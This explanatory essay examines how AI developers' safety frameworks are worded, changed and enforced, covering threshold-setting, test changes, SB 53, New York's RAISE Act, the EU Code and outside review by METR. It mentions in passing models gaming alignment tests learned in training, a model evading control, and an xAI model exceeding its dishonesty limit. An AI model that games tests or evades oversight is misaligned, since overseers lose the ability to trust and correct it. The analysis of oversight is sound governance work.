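A developer can set a threshold just above the score it expects its next model to reach. Suppose its best model scores 58% and it expects the next one to score 68%. A threshold of 70% looks strict but won't affect either model if the forecast is right. According to METR, the European Union's code of practice calls for at least one risk level that the model hasn't reached, but this requirement doesn't determine how far above the model's current level the threshold must be. Publishing the current score and the forecast beside the threshold would make the developer's choice easier to judge.

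A developer can also train a model to do well or badly on a particular test. Keeping some questions secret makes this harder for the model's trainers, but then outsiders can't tell whether the test has changed. The developer could solve that by publishing a hash of the test file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

Tests also go out of date. Anthropic's first policy called for using 1% of a model's computing power to draw out its abilities. The company later dropped such details because specific methods "may become outdated when new research developments are introduced". This is a good reason to put the tests in an annex that a developer can change quickly, and to keep the level of danger it will accept and its promised response in the main text, where the notice period applies.

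Before switching tests, the developer should run the old and new tests on the same model and publish both scores. If the model scores 62% on the old test and 35% on the new one, and the threshold stays at 50%, the model will no longer cross it. The new test may be more accurate, but readers who see both scores can ask whether the change is justified.

The most serious drawback of strict wording is that developers may respond by promising less. They face no pressure to promise a pause comparable to the laws and journal rules that push researchers to register their trials. A drafter who insisted on all ten clauses might end up with no commitment.

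It therefore makes sense to start with the redline, the reasons, the notice period and the side-by-side reports. None of these requires a company to build a new safeguard or stop training, so a company that wants flexibility has less reason to refuse them. A developer that needs a looser rule to release a model would have to wait 60 days, but a company that refuses even that is asking the public to trust changes without time to examine them.

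### A redraft of one of Anthropic's clauses

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic promises a separate analysis, in addition to its regular Risk Reports, when it releases a much stronger model. This is one of the policy's firmer promises, worded with a plain "will", but most of its key terms are open to interpretation.

| Anthropic's wording | Problem | Change in the redraft |
|---|---|---|
| "publicly deploy" | A limited preview might not count | Defines release by who can use the model |
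| "we determine" | Anthropic doesn't have to publish its decision | Requires a published decision for every release |
| "significantly more capable" | No measure | Names an index and a number of points |
| Comparison with models analysed for weapons, misalignment "or" automated research | An earlier model may count even if Anthropic analysed only one of these risks | Requires all three |
| "When" it deploys the model | No exact deadline | Sets the day of release |

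A redraft could read as follows.

> On or before the day we release a model, the Responsible Scaling Officer will publish the model's score on Capability Index 1.0 and a decision on whether it is significantly more capable than every earlier model for which we have published a risk analysis covering chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment and automated research. If it is, we will publish an analysis of all three risks by the same day. A model is significantly more capable if it scores at least 3 points higher than every such earlier model, or if the Officer judges that it is for any other reason. If we cannot score a model, we will treat it as significantly more capable. We release a model on the first day that anyone outside Anthropic, other than testers under contract, can use it.

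Suppose Anthropic gave 300 customers a preview of a model on March 1, then opened it to everyone and published its analysis on April 20. The model scored four points higher than any earlier one. Under the current clause, Anthropic could say that the analysis was on time because the preview wasn't a public deployment, or that it owed no analysis because it didn't consider four points significant. Under the redraft, the analysis would be 50 days late.

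The redraft is much longer, and the three points are a placeholder that Anthropic would have to replace after looking at the gaps between its past models. A general index can miss a sharp improvement in one field, such as virology, so the Officer can still decide that a model qualifies. Anthropic could probably do much of the analysis in the system card it already publishes with a new model, but having that card ready before a preview would be harder.

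### What each choice would have caught

In this grid, "yes" means the clause would have let an outsider show the problem from published documents, or would have kept the old rule in force long enough to matter. "Partly" means the clause would have helped but left room for dispute.

| Drafting choice | xAI: model over its dishonesty limit | Google: old tests for Deep Think | OpenAI: weaker audit promise | Anthropic: more insiders excluded | Anthropic: staff survey on Opus 4.6 | Anthropic: promise to pause dropped | Anthropic: July 2026 research threshold | OpenAI: framework update missing |
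|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number and fixed test | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Default when a test fails | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Defined terms | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Dates | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Named decision-maker | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Public competitor notice | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
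| Redline with reasons | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Notice period | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Old text for models in training | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Old and new thresholds together | No | No | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | No |

The insider exclusion gets a "partly" for numbers and definitions because a cap on how many employees Anthropic could exclude would have settled most of that dispute. The competitor notice would not have exposed any of these cases, but it is the only one of the ten that would reveal an unannounced use of a competitor clause.

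These clauses would have made the least difference to the promise to pause. Anthropic removed it openly and explained why, so the clauses would mainly have given critics two months to argue before the change took effect.

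## Using law and outside review to keep the text in place

Strict drafting alone can't keep a commitment in place, because a developer that promises 60 days' notice of every change can give notice that it is deleting the promise. A law or an outside reviewer could make the text harder to change. California, New York and the European Union all have rules on safety frameworks, but developers still write the frameworks themselves.

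### What the laws require

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These companies must write, publish and comply with a framework that covers ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of model weights, and risks from models they use internally.

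The duty to comply is the law's biggest addition. A company that breaks its own framework now risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation as well as criticism.

Unlike the White House and Seoul pledges, SB 53 also sets a deadline for safety reports. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A company therefore can't postpone the report by calling a product a preview if customers are already using it for their own work.

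New York's RAISE Act copies most of this. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). In the table, New York's duties come from the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the penalties come from a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

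| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail" how it "handles" the same ten |
| After a material change | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | The same |
| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours |
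| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who can sue | The attorney general | The attorney general |

The EU's requirements for frameworks are in a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which binds the developers that sign it. Gallagher describes its obligations as similar to those in the two states. OpenAI describes how it meets them in its Frontier Governance Framework. It assesses the framework at least once every 12 months, and every six months it decides whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It can skip an update if, for example, a model's abilities haven't materially changed or a more capable model is less than a month away. If it finds that it hasn't adhered to the Code, it must draw up a plan to fix the problem.

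In Europe, this document serves only as a public summary of OpenAI's full framework, so someone who compares two versions of it could miss a change in the full text.

### What happens when a framework gets weaker

Both states allow a developer to weaken its framework. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer sets thresholds and applies safeguards, but it doesn't specify how low the thresholds or how strong the safeguards must be. Nobody outside the company has to approve a change. If the change is material, the company must publish the new text and a justification for the change within 30 days.

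The 30 days start when the developer makes the change, so the public may learn of it too late to object. Suppose a developer's framework promises outside tests for biological weapons before each release. On May 1 the company changes "will" to "may", on May 10 it releases a model without the tests, and on May 31 it publishes the new text with a short justification. It has met the disclosure deadline, but the public learned of the change three weeks after the release. The statute doesn't specify which version binds the company in the meantime, so the attorney general could argue that the published one still did. Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter, because it requires the company to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect.

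SB 53 also leaves "material" undefined. Anthropic called its wider exclusion of insiders in May 2025 a "minor revision", and a company that saw a change to its legally required framework the same way might conclude that it need not justify the change. New York's act has a section on rulemaking, so regulators there may be able to settle such questions.

The duty to justify changes would still improve on some past practice. If SB 53 had covered OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company would have had to justify its unlogged change on outside audits or argue that the change wasn't material.

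The EU's Code seems to come closest to setting a minimum. OpenAI commits to keeping its Frontier Governance Framework "state-of-the-art" under both the Code and California's law. A regulator could use that standard to object to a framework that had fallen behind other developers'. But the standard depends on what the rest of the industry does, so it would offer less protection if every developer weakened its framework at the same time.

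California also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. This rule isn't limited to the framework, so it could cover a claim in a voluntary policy or a system card. A developer that kept advertising a promise to pause after dropping it might well break the rule.

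The rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. It is also limited by the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Anthropic's public statement that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2" would probably be safe on both grounds, since it matched the company's central estimate and was about the pace of research.

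### Two documents at each company

SB 53 requires a developer to follow a framework, but the developer can choose which document serves as that framework. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document for this purpose.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and then published its Frontier Compliance Framework just before the law took effect. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, objects that this left Anthropic with a voluntary policy containing detailed commitments and a legally binding document that is "vague and discretionary". Gallagher expects other companies to follow if the one with the strongest reputation for safety treats the law this way.

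Anthropic says in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it wants to keep the policy focused on its "most central measures" and not expand it to cover every legal duty. The policy is also about larger disasters, such as threats to human existence, whereas California's definition starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries. These are good reasons to have a second document, but they don't explain why it should promise less about the risks both documents cover, as Gallagher says it does.

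Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, 54 days after the new law took effect. Having a policy separate from its legal framework probably made little difference. If the policy had been the legal framework, Anthropic could still have removed the promise, but it would have had to publish a justification within 30 days, and it published a long one immediately anyway.

The separation between the voluntary policy and the compliance framework matters more when a company openly breaks a commitment. If Anthropic failed to publish its next Risk Report, it would break its voluntary policy, but California could penalise it for breaking its compliance framework only if that document contained the same promise.

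OpenAI's pair is easier to compare.

| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks | Meeting the laws in California and Europe |
| Models covered | Doesn't depend on a legal computing threshold | Depends on the legal thresholds |
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion |
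| Highest level for cyberattacks | Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards | No halt specified; no deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Outside experts | Evaluate a model if OpenAI thinks it warranted and they are available | OpenAI "may solicit" their input |
| Changes | Leadership decides after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group | A changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update |

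The legal document is stricter in some respects, such as its deadline for explaining changes, but it omits OpenAI's most demanding promise, which is to halt development at the highest level for cyberattacks. That promise appears only in the voluntary document, although both describe the level in almost the same words. So when OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September 2026, its promise to halt was in a document that SB 53 probably doesn't cover.

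"Probably" is necessary because OpenAI writes that the two frameworks "together describe" its practices, and the legal one refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for governance details. A lawyer could argue that this makes parts of the Preparedness Framework binding, but a reference to an appendix on governance would be a weak basis for enforcing a halt.

OpenAI says that it will keep using the Preparedness Framework where its practices go beyond what the law requires. Keeping these commitments voluntary has an advantage, because if every ambitious promise carried a penalty, a company's lawyers would want fewer of them, and the public would learn less about what the company intends. But it also means that a developer faces the smallest penalties for breaking its strongest promises.

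A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations isn't a frontier model under SB 53, however dangerous it is, so a developer's voluntary framework may be the only text that applies to it.

### Who can bring a case

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53, so a watchdog group can allege a violation but can't take it to court. The Midas Project made such an allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI disputes it.

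In a lawsuit over that release, the court would first have to decide which document was OpenAI's legal framework in February 2026, since the Frontier Governance Framework dates from May. It would then have to interpret the disputed table in the Preparedness Framework. Sincerely misreading the table might not help OpenAI much, because SB 53's good-faith exemption covers *statements*, not failures to follow a framework. The size of a penalty does depend on how serious the violation was.

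A similar dispute would be harder to bring now, because OpenAI could reply that the table is in its voluntary framework and that its legal framework has no equivalent table.

The $1 million penalty is also small, at 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Gallagher puts Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at close to $20 billion a year, or $1 million about every 26 minutes. The statute has no rule for counting violations when a model stays on sale for months without a required safeguard, so a company could owe more than one penalty. A court's finding that a company broke its safety framework might worry customers and investors more than the fine would.

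Employees may be better placed than outsiders to report a breach. Safety staff at Google, for example, could know which tests the company ran before it updated Deep Think. SB 53 protects staff who are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general that their company has violated the law. Starting in 2027, the attorney general must produce an annual anonymized summary of these reports. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on what the company has done about a report. New York's final act left out whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

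Both state laws could also lose their force. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws. Gallagher points out that the White House did not recommend replacing them with a federal requirement for safety frameworks.

### What outside reviewers can see and publish

A court can interpret a framework only after something has gone wrong and the attorney general has sued. Before a release, the developer interprets its own framework. Gallagher notes that no independent body could have settled the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex before the model shipped. Outside reviewers can tell the public that they disagree with a developer, but they can't overrule it.

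Once Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed its research threshold, it must get a full outside review of any "significantly redacted" Risk Report on that model. A report counts as significantly redacted if the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board *or* the Long-Term Benefit Trust thinks the public version leaves out too much. This test is well designed because any one of the four can make the finding, so management can't block a finding by the Trust. The Trust can also request a review, and since version 3.2 Anthropic has needed the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's website.

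Reviewers must have experience testing for dangerous abilities and know how such tests can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved may not have a close personal relationship with anyone there. The policy gives, as an example of unsuitable reviewers, teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. The word "entirely" makes this exclusion too narrow, since a group that earned 90% of its income from AI developers would pass.

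Anthropic must send reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust. It can withhold only what it must to obey the law or preserve its legal rights. The reviewers assess the reasoning, describe where they disagree, and judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable and whether any are relevant to a disagreement. They must protect confidential information, but Anthropic promises not to restrict anything else they publish, including complaints about how it treated them.

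These terms are stronger than those some reviewers have worked under. METR's staff reviewed the part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report on misaligned models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes after receiving the company's comments.

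A veto is a problem even if the company never uses it, because outsiders can't see suppressed reviews. Suppose reviewers write ten reports, four of them critical, and the company vetoes three of the critical ones. The public sees seven reports, one of them critical, and concludes that reviewers object about 14% of the time, when the true figure is 40%.

METR had better terms for the two reviews it published on November 5. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's assessment of Anthropic's acceleration, and METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers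 move faster.

That is a legitimate reason, and here it also serves safety, since publishing the details might speed up the whole industry. But readers who learn that the best evidence is missing still can't evaluate it. The right to disclose redactions lets readers know how much they are taking on trust. It works best when little is missing, as in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

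The better terms came with deeper access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. It presents this as a way to be accountable for evidence it can't publish. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

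Most outside review examines how dangerous the models are rather than whether the company kept its promises. Anthropic's policy requires a third-party review, about once a year, of whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. This review does not assess whether the results were good, and the policy does not commit Anthropic to publishing it. Publishing it would be one of the easiest improvements Anthropic could make, because the company already has to commission it.

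OpenAI promises less. Under its legal framework, it "may" ask outside experts to test safeguards or give an opinion on a proposed release, but it is not required to.

### Auditors, and standards that developers don't write

Both states considered requiring outside audits. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, a delay meant to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law requires only that a developer's framework describe its approach to using third parties. MultiState reports that New York also dropped its audit requirement.

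Gallagher thinks audits are necessary but not sufficient. An auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably find that it had, because on Gallagher's account the document is easy to satisfy. Since an audit can be no more demanding than the text it uses, Gallagher wants someone other than the developers to write the standards, as in accounting, where a private nonprofit board writes the rules for American companies and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board.

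Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a more flexible arrangement, which Gallagher also describes. The government would decide what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private bodies to work out how to achieve and check them. Competition between these bodies should encourage better methods, but it could also encourage leniency if developers could choose the least demanding body. The arrangement would therefore depend heavily on how strictly the government supervised the bodies.

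Anthropic accepts part of this argument. It writes in its policy that the best way to implement its recommendations for the industry would be for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough. Until that happens, it suggests that standards bodies and auditors could do some of this on a voluntary basis.

The main objection is that AI changes too fast for fixed standards. Gallagher reports Dean Ball's argument that policymakers can't yet define the best standards and that SB 53's lack of detail is arguably a strength. The history of Anthropic's tests supports this. A law written in 2023 might have required autonomy tests that most leading models now pass, and legislators would have needed years to replace them. Gallagher agrees that policymakers shouldn't write the technical rules, but doesn't think this means the companies should.

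Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises another problem that even an expert board would face. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Models may also do well on alignment tests because they learned to game them during training. Cotra thinks auditors could eventually be valuable, but worries that people are talking about verification before the science can support it, and would like companies to publish more of their evidence first.

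This is a strong argument against certifying that a model is safe, but a much weaker one against checking facts. An auditor doesn't need a theory of misalignment to find out which "additional safety evaluations" Google ran on Deep Think, when Anthropic assessed its internal Model 2, or how many employees the insider exclusion covers. Several disputes over these frameworks have lasted because nobody outside the company could check such facts.

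Ball's objection has a similar limit. Thresholds and tests go out of date, but rules about how a company may change its text don't depend on the technology. California could replace "within 30 days" with "at least 60 days before the change takes effect", and could require a redline with each new version, without deciding how to measure a dangerous ability. It could apply the same rule to voluntary safety policies, so that a company could no longer hide what happened to a promise by moving it out of the legal document. Developers might respond by publishing thinner voluntary policies, which is a reason to penalize them for failing to disclose a change rather than for missing an ambitious goal.
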